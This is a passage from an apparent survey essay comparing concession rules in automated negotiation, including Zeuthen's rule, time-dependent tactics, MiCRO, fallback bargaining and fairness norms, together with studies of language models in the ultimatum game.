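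The commenter suggests that the baker phone the customer before baking, when not baking still saves $1. A customer who is certain to want bread would then agree to pay $1.01. One who has an even chance of wanting it could agree to pay $2.02 if she does. But if she might want the bread a lot or only a little, the price has to average $1.01 across all the cases, and in each case she would prefer the cost to be covered in the others.

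## Concession and exploitation in negotiating software

Researchers have built programs that bargain over tasks, prices and contracts since at least the 1990s. Most of these programs open with the deal that is best for themselves and offer the other side more with each concession, whereas Yudkowsky's schedule opens at a fair point and leaves the other side with less at each concession. A seller using the usual method might ask for $100, then $90, then $80, so a buyer who holds out gets a better price. How much a stubborn opponent can gain depends on what makes the program concede.

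### Conceding to avoid a breakdown

*A negotiating protocol for group decision support systems* (2021) credits the monotonic concession protocol to Rosenschein and Zlotkin's 1994 work on how agents can share out tasks. Each of the two agents first proposes the deal that is best for itself. If neither is satisfied with the other's proposal, at least one has to concede by offering the other a higher payoff, which lowers its own. This continues until they agree. In the standard version, the talks end without a deal if neither concedes.

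The protocol doesn't determine which agent should concede. A common answer is a rule from the economist Frederik Zeuthen, which compares how much each side would lose from a breakdown. Suppose the fallback is worth 0 to A, A's own proposal would give it U, and B's proposal would give it V. If A insists on its proposal and the talks then fail with probability r, A expects (1 − r)U. This equals V when

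r = (U − V)/U

This number is A's risk, the highest chance of a breakdown that A would tolerate rather than accept B's terms. The agent with the lower risk concedes just enough to make the other agent's risk the lower one.

If A demands 90 out of 100 and B demands 80, A's risk is (90 − 20)/90, or 78 percent, and B's is (80 − 10)/80, or 87.5 percent. A has the lower risk, so it concedes by lowering its demand to just under 80. B then has the lower risk and concedes in turn, and they continue until they are close to an even split.

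By simple algebra, A's risk is lower than B's exactly when A's proposal has the smaller product of the two payoffs. Here the products are 90 × 10 = 900 for A's proposal and 20 × 80 = 1,600 for B's. The agent whose proposal has the smaller product always concedes, so two agents that follow the rule end up near the Nash solution. But each must know the other's utilities, so an agent can still gain by misreporting its own.

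An agent following this rule concedes little to a stubborn opponent. If B demands 90 and never moves, A starts at 100 and concedes until it demands 89. B then has the lower risk and should concede under the rule, so A stops, and both get nothing. The same happens if B refuses to move from 55 because it sincerely believes it should get that much, except that A stops at 54. When the two risks are equal, the rule requires both agents to concede, though each would do better if only the other did, as in a small game of Chicken.

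The agents in *A Multi-Agent Consensus Protocol for Stable Software Remodularization* (2026) still use this logic. They negotiate over how to regroup the modules of a large program, and they make a larger concession only when no smaller one is left.

### Conceding by the clock

Other programs concede as a deadline approaches. Faratin, Sierra and Jennings described tactics for such agents in a 1998 article, *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents*, which *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) still cites. Rubio Bizcaino (2022), in *Investigation of the fairness metrics in automated negotiations*, gives a simple formula for the share of its maximum payoff that an agent demands at time t:

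T(t) = 1 − t^(1/e)

Time runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, and e sets the shape of the curve. A Boulware agent (e below 1) makes most of its concessions near the deadline, while a Conceder (e above 1) makes most of them early. When two agents divide 100 and the maximum demand is the full 100, the demands are as follows.

| Agent | e | Demand halfway | Demand with a tenth of the time left | Time elapsed when it would accept 10 |
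|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardliner | 0.05 | 100 | 88 | 99.5% |
| Boulware | 0.5 | 75 | 19 | 95% |
| Linear | 1 | 50 | 10 | 90% |
| Conceder | 2 | 29 | 5 | 81% |

These agents ignore what the opponent does. If B demands 90 and never moves, every agent in the table eventually accepts 10, and e determines only how long B has to wait. The tougher agent also gets more when both agents concede. By the formula, a Boulware agent gets about 72 against a Conceder, and a Hardliner gets about 83 against a Boulware agent. Two Hardliners still reach an even split just before the deadline, so a designer has good reason to make an agent tougher unless delay is harmful or the talks may break down early.

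An agent can refuse any deal below a set minimum, but if that minimum is only what it would get without a deal, the opponent can still take nearly all the gains from agreement.

Rubio Bizcaino ran 20 tournaments among seven programs, including these four. The programs bargained over seven issues with ten options each, for up to 200 rounds, and got nothing if they failed to agree. The Hardliner's deals were the furthest from the Nash solution on average, at a distance of 0.257, with each side's utility running from 0 to 1. Its negotiations lasted 194 rounds on average, compared with 45 for the Conceder.

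However, distance from the Nash solution is a poor test of whether an agent was designed to be fair. The agent with the best result, 0.129, was designed to be fair, but a program that made random offers, subject to a rough minimum for itself, averaged 0.131.

Standard tactics of this kind never take back a concession. Winoto, McCalla and Vassileva, in *Non-Monotonic-Offers Bargaining Protocol* (2004), argue that agents should sometimes be able to. For example, a buyer who wants a stock forecast before the market opens may value it less as the day goes on, so its offers should fall. In their models, allowing reversals is at least as good for the agents as forbidding them. But reversals also let a seller move its price up and down to mislead buyers who accept an offer when they expect the next one to be worse.

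### Conceding only in reply

An agent can protect itself from a hardliner by conceding only when the other side does. The tit-for-tat agent in Rubio Bizcaino's tournaments measures how much the opponent's latest offer raised the agent's payoff, then gives up the same amount. Among the deals that reduce its payoff by that amount, it offers the one it estimates is best for the opponent. This agent had the average distance of 0.129.

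Its negotiations took 187 rounds on average, nearly as many as the Hardliner's. Its bidding rule also didn't protect it in the last round, when every program in the tournaments accepted any offer because ending without a deal was worth nothing. An opponent that made the final offer could therefore hold out until then and set the terms.

MiCRO, which Dave de Jonge introduced in 2022, follows an even simpler rule. The name stands for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers". Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe how it works:

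1. The agent lists all possible deals from best to worst for itself.
2. On its turn, it counts the different offers that each side has made so far.
3. If it has made no more than the opponent, it proposes the next deal on its list. Otherwise, it repeats one of its earlier offers at random.
4. It accepts an offer that is at least as good for it as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.
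5. It never proposes or accepts anything worse for it than no deal.

When two MiCRO agents divide 100 in whole units, each lowers its demand one unit at a time until they meet at 50. If the opponent demands 90 and never lowers that demand, a MiCRO agent asks for 100, then 99, and concedes no further. The agent needs a ranking of the possible deals, but no model of the opponent or parameters to tune.

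MiCRO came ninth of 19 entrants in the 2022 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly tournament for bargaining programs, and second of 15 in 2023. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that a later analysis found it formed the best empirical Nash equilibrium among the 2022 entrants. In an empirical equilibrium, no agent would gain by switching to another of the tested programs while its opponents kept theirs. Tournament rankings are a different measure because a program can also score well by exploiting weak entrants. De Jonge concludes that the competition's bargaining problems may be too simple to show what more sophisticated programs can do, and presents MiCRO as a benchmark rather than a practical negotiator.

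MiCRO counts the opponent's offers but doesn't measure how much utility the opponent gives up in each one. Suppose the opponent's ten best deals are worth between 95 and 100 to it, while MiCRO's range from 100 down to 55. After ten new offers each, the opponent has given up 5 and MiCRO 45. Where some deals are bad for both sides, an opponent could even propose those one after another, and MiCRO would answer each with a real concession. The fairness schedule avoids this problem because it limits the opponent's final payoff, but it requires the agent to know that payoff.

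With three or more negotiators, the agent must choose whose concessions to match. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues considered matching the opponent that has made the most new offers, the average opponent, or the one that has made the fewest. If two agents match the opponent with the most new offers and the third is a hardliner, the two keep responding to each other's concessions and may end up proposing a deal that is excellent for the hardliner and terrible for themselves. Matching the average can lead to the same result, so the team chose to match the opponent with the fewest new offers.

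This choice created a deadlock. An agent due to make a new offer might instead accept an existing one. If a third agent then rejected that offer, there was no new offer to consider, and the same moves could repeat forever. The team solved this by counting an acceptance as a concession too. The resulting program outperformed the winners of the 2015, 2017 and 2018 competitions and formed an empirical Nash equilibrium, but a single hardliner can now stop the group from reaching a deal.

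### Moving down in lockstep

Brams and Kilgour (2001), in *Fallback Bargaining*, propose a procedure in which the bargainers do not control how fast they concede. Each bargainer submits a ranking of the possible deals. The procedure starts with a list of each bargainer's first choice, then adds second choices, and so on, until at least one deal is on every list. There may be more than one such deal, but each is Pareto-optimal, falls in the middle or higher of every bargainer's ranking, and maximizes the satisfaction of the least satisfied bargainer.

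Suppose A ranks five plans 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 from best to worst, and B ranks them in reverse. After three steps, A's list contains plans 1, 2 and 3 and B's contains 5, 4 and 3, so they settle on plan 3.

The procedure also lets bargainers say where they would rather have no deal, and they can lie about this. If B claims to prefer no deal to anything below its second choice, plan 4, it never moves past that plan. A continues down its own list until it reaches plan 4, and B gets its second choice instead of its third. If A tells the same lie, they never agree on a plan, and both get nothing although each would have accepted any of the five. Brams and Kilgour recognize that a bargainer can sometimes gain by lying, but they think the risk of no deal, the worst outcome for both, may well deter people, especially when they know little about each other.

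Lying in fallback bargaining hurts the liar only if the other side also lies or really prefers no deal, whereas the penalty in Yudkowsky's schedule can leave an overclaimer worse off even against an honest opponent. But two honest bargainers waste nothing in fallback bargaining, even if they disagree about fairness.

The table compares the rules when an opponent demands 90 out of 100 and accepts nothing less.

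| Rule | What prompts a concession | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zeuthen's rule | Having the lower risk | Stops at 89, no deal |
| Time-dependent tactics | The clock | Accepts 10 near the deadline |
| Tit-for-tat | The opponent's concessions | Never moves, no deal unless it gives in at the deadline |
| MiCRO | The opponent's new offers | Stops at 99, no deal |
| Fallback bargaining | A fixed procedure | Accepts 10 |
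| Fairness schedule (fair point 50, rate 0.5) | The lack of a better deal both accept | No deal, since an agent left with 10 allows the opponent only 30 |

The schedule does no better here than Zeuthen's rule or MiCRO. It has an advantage only when the opponent claims too much but would accept less.

### Evolved agents with a fairness check

Gerding, van Bragt and La Poutré (2003), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation Processes by Evolutionary Simulation*, came close to testing the lottery rule, under which an agent accepts unfair offers only some of the time. They started with two populations of 25 random strategies. Each strategy specified what to offer and accept in every round. It bargained with every strategy in the other population, and its average payoff determined whether it survived. New strategies were slightly altered copies of existing ones.

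The agents negotiated over two issues. One population valued the first issue at 0.7 and the second at 0.3, and the other had the opposite values, so each side got 0.7 if it won the issue it cared about more. After 1,000 generations without a fairness norm or a risk that the talks would end early, about 80 percent of deals came in the last round, and the side that made the last offer took almost everything.

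The researchers then added a fairness check. Even when an offer was good enough for the responder's strategy, the responder accepted it only with a probability that rose with the responder's payoff. They tried five versions of this check, from weak to strict, in three-round negotiations.

When responders applied the check only in the last round, the outcome depended heavily on its strictness. With the weakest version, the last proposer still came out well ahead, and with the next weakest, both sides had payoffs of about 0.7. Under the stricter versions, so many final offers failed that the second-to-last round became the effective deadline, and the side proposing in that round gained the advantage. When responders applied the check in every round, all but the weakest version led to nearly equal payoffs. The strictest version lowered both sides' payoffs because more negotiations failed.

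For the second-strictest version, Gerding and colleagues also calculated that rational players dividing a single pie of size 1 would earn 0.419 for the first player and 0.391 for the second. The evolved agents earned 0.391 and 0.412, respectively. The predicted figures match those produced by the rule discussed earlier, in which a responder accepts a share x with probability x. With three rounds and alternating offers, that rule wastes only about a fifth of the pie, because a side that refuses usually gets another chance to make a deal.

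The experiment shows that random refusal can push self-interested proposers toward fair offers, but not that responders would choose to refuse, because the researchers imposed the refusals and evolution could not remove them. The lottery rule requires refusal probabilities that leave a greedy proposer expecting just less than its fair share, and the experiment's probabilities weren't set that way.

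All agents used the same check, but they did not always settle on a single division. In another version, the first population valued both issues equally and the second valued them at 0.2 and 0.8. The Nash solution gives the two sides 0.5 and 0.8, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 0.62. The deals usually formed two clusters, although the strategies contained no information about either solution.

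Gerding and colleagues also found that competition could replace the fairness check, but only when looking for another partner cost almost nothing. When agents could try up to five partners, with a single offer in each meeting, responders got about 0.68 without any norm. A cost of 0.05 for each new partner reduced this to about 0.15, even though four extra searches would have cost only 0.2 in total.

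### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when agents have different norms. They trained agents separately, as two companies might, and then had them play together. Some agents learned to maximize a welfare function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are for both players overall.

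In the simplest of their games, two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. The utilitarian function, which adds up the payoffs, is highest when both choose B. The egalitarian function, which takes the lower payoff, is highest when both choose S. The Nash solution is a coin toss between these two outcomes. An agent that always plays B and one that always plays S never coordinate, although each follows a reasonable principle.

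In a more complex game, two agents collected coins on a grid. They had to work together to collect some coins, which benefited one agent more than the other. Each agent could also collect certain coins alone. A utilitarian pair always went for the shared coins, while a pair that disliked inequality sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take one of its own. The researchers scored each pair from 0, for a complete breakdown, to 1, for the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions.

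Two separately trained utilitarian agents scored 0.82, while a utilitarian agent paired with an inequality-averse one scored 0.12. The score was lower partly because the agents punished opponents that broke their norm. Some treated behavior based on another impartial norm as selfish and retaliated against it. Separately trained agents typically avoided this problem in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate.

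Stastny and colleagues then built adaptive agents that could follow either norm. If the opponent's behavior fitted a different norm on an agent's list, the agent chose again at random from the list. It punished only behavior that fitted no norm on the list. A utilitarian agent paired with an adaptive agent scored 0.69. In the simpler game, two agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no norm in common.

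Adaptive agents are easy to exploit, because an opponent that accepts only one norm always gets that norm. In the game with B and S, suppose the first player accepts either norm and the second accepts only S. The first player eventually switches to S, and both get 2. The second player would have got only 1 if it had been willing to play B.

Under Stuart Armstrong's no-penalty rule, the first player would get 2 and the second would get 1, because each gets what the other considers fair for it. They could do this by both playing B a third of the time, both playing S a third of the time and wasting the remaining third. The first player gets the same as when it gives in, but the second no longer profits from being stubborn. Schedules with a penalty rate of 0.1 would give them about 1.88 and 0.79, which is still much better than nothing.

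Stastny and colleagues prove a limit that closely resembles Armstrong's rule. If each norm is an equilibrium when both players follow it, a player that meets someone with a different norm can't get more than it would by following that norm too. Otherwise, it would have had a reason to deviate from that norm. A policy that beats this limit against a range of opponents can't be an equilibrium, so somebody can exploit it. Agents that haven't prepared for a clash of norms can do far worse than the limit. If each responds to a deviation by permanently choosing whatever hurts the other most, both can end up with no more than the lowest payoff their opponent can force on them.

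The experiments assume that agents know each other's payoffs, and the researchers chose the list of norms by hand. They suggest training agents that can discuss which principles to use. Jesse Clifton, one of the researchers, later co-wrote the papers on renegotiation programs discussed above.

### Language models in the ultimatum game

Training shapes how language models negotiate, even if nobody has programmed them with a bargaining rule. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game for stakes of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. They varied whether the model played for itself or for a human, and whether its opponent was a human or another AI. They ran each combination at least 50 times, starting the model afresh each time.

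As proposers, the models said how much they would offer. As responders, they named the smallest share they would accept.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral (7B) | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | 36.3% |

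People usually offer a little over 40 percent. GPT-5 mini came closest to the textbook prediction that a proposer offers almost nothing and a responder accepts it. Two models gave away more than half on average, which Araujo and Uhlig call an "altruistic mode". They suspect this comes from training models to be helpful and polite, but they didn't test it. The models often described rejection as the main danger when explaining themselves, and generosity as the way to avoid it.

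The models did not play against each other, but the averages give a rough idea of what would happen if they did. Suppose each model always made its average offer and applied its average minimum, and met all six models, including a copy of itself. GPT-5 mini would keep only about 15 percent of the pie as a proposer, because only its copy would accept its offer. Gemma would do best, with about 51 percent.

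As a responder, GPT-5 mini would get about 40 percent, because it would accept every offer. Mistral would get about 22 percent, because it would reject the four lowest offers. But if proposers learned each model's minimum and offered exactly that, GPT-5 mini would get 0.2 percent and Mistral 46.7 percent. The lenient agents in the linear model had the same weakness as GPT-5 mini.

Average offers don't show how much a model's behavior varies between situations. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that, with a $10 stake and an AI opponent, Llama 3.3 offered about 92 percent of the stake when it played for itself and about 20 percent when it advised a human. DeepSeek offered about 27 percentage points more to humans than to AIs, and Gemma offered about 24 points less. An AI that passed itself off as a person could therefore get a much better offer from DeepSeek.

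Four of the models offered a smaller share as the stake rose, Gemma offered a larger one, and only GPT-5 mini offered about the same share. On the fitted trend, Llama 3.2 offered 83 percent of $10 but only 44 percent of $10,000. An opponent could exploit this decline by splitting one large deal into many small ones.

Some models would even have rejected their own offers. When DeepSeek advised a human who was dividing money with an AI, it proposed giving the AI about 10 percent. When it took the AI's side, it required at least about 13 to 27 percent, depending on the stake. A copy of DeepSeek on the AI's side would therefore have rejected the offer, and the human would have received nothing.

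The models' statements about fairness were no more consistent. Many models moved away from an equal split when the stake or the opponent changed but still justified their offers as fair. Most often they presented fairness as a way to get an offer accepted. An agent bargaining with such a model so can't treat its statements about fairness as evidence of a consistent view of what split is fair, even if those statements aren't meant to deceive.

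Instructions can also change the results. Araujo and Uhlig did not give their models a personality, while other researchers they cite have told models to be "greedy" or "fair". All six models are small or medium-sized, and five of them ran on an ordinary laptop, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

Araujo and Uhlig did not test the fairness schedule or the lottery rule, and neither did Gerding and colleagues or Stastny and colleagues. Asking a responder for a single minimum rules out the lottery, because one number can't express a policy of accepting 40 percent five times in six. A direct test would let models commit to such odds, or to a full schedule, and show opponents that commitment before they make offers.
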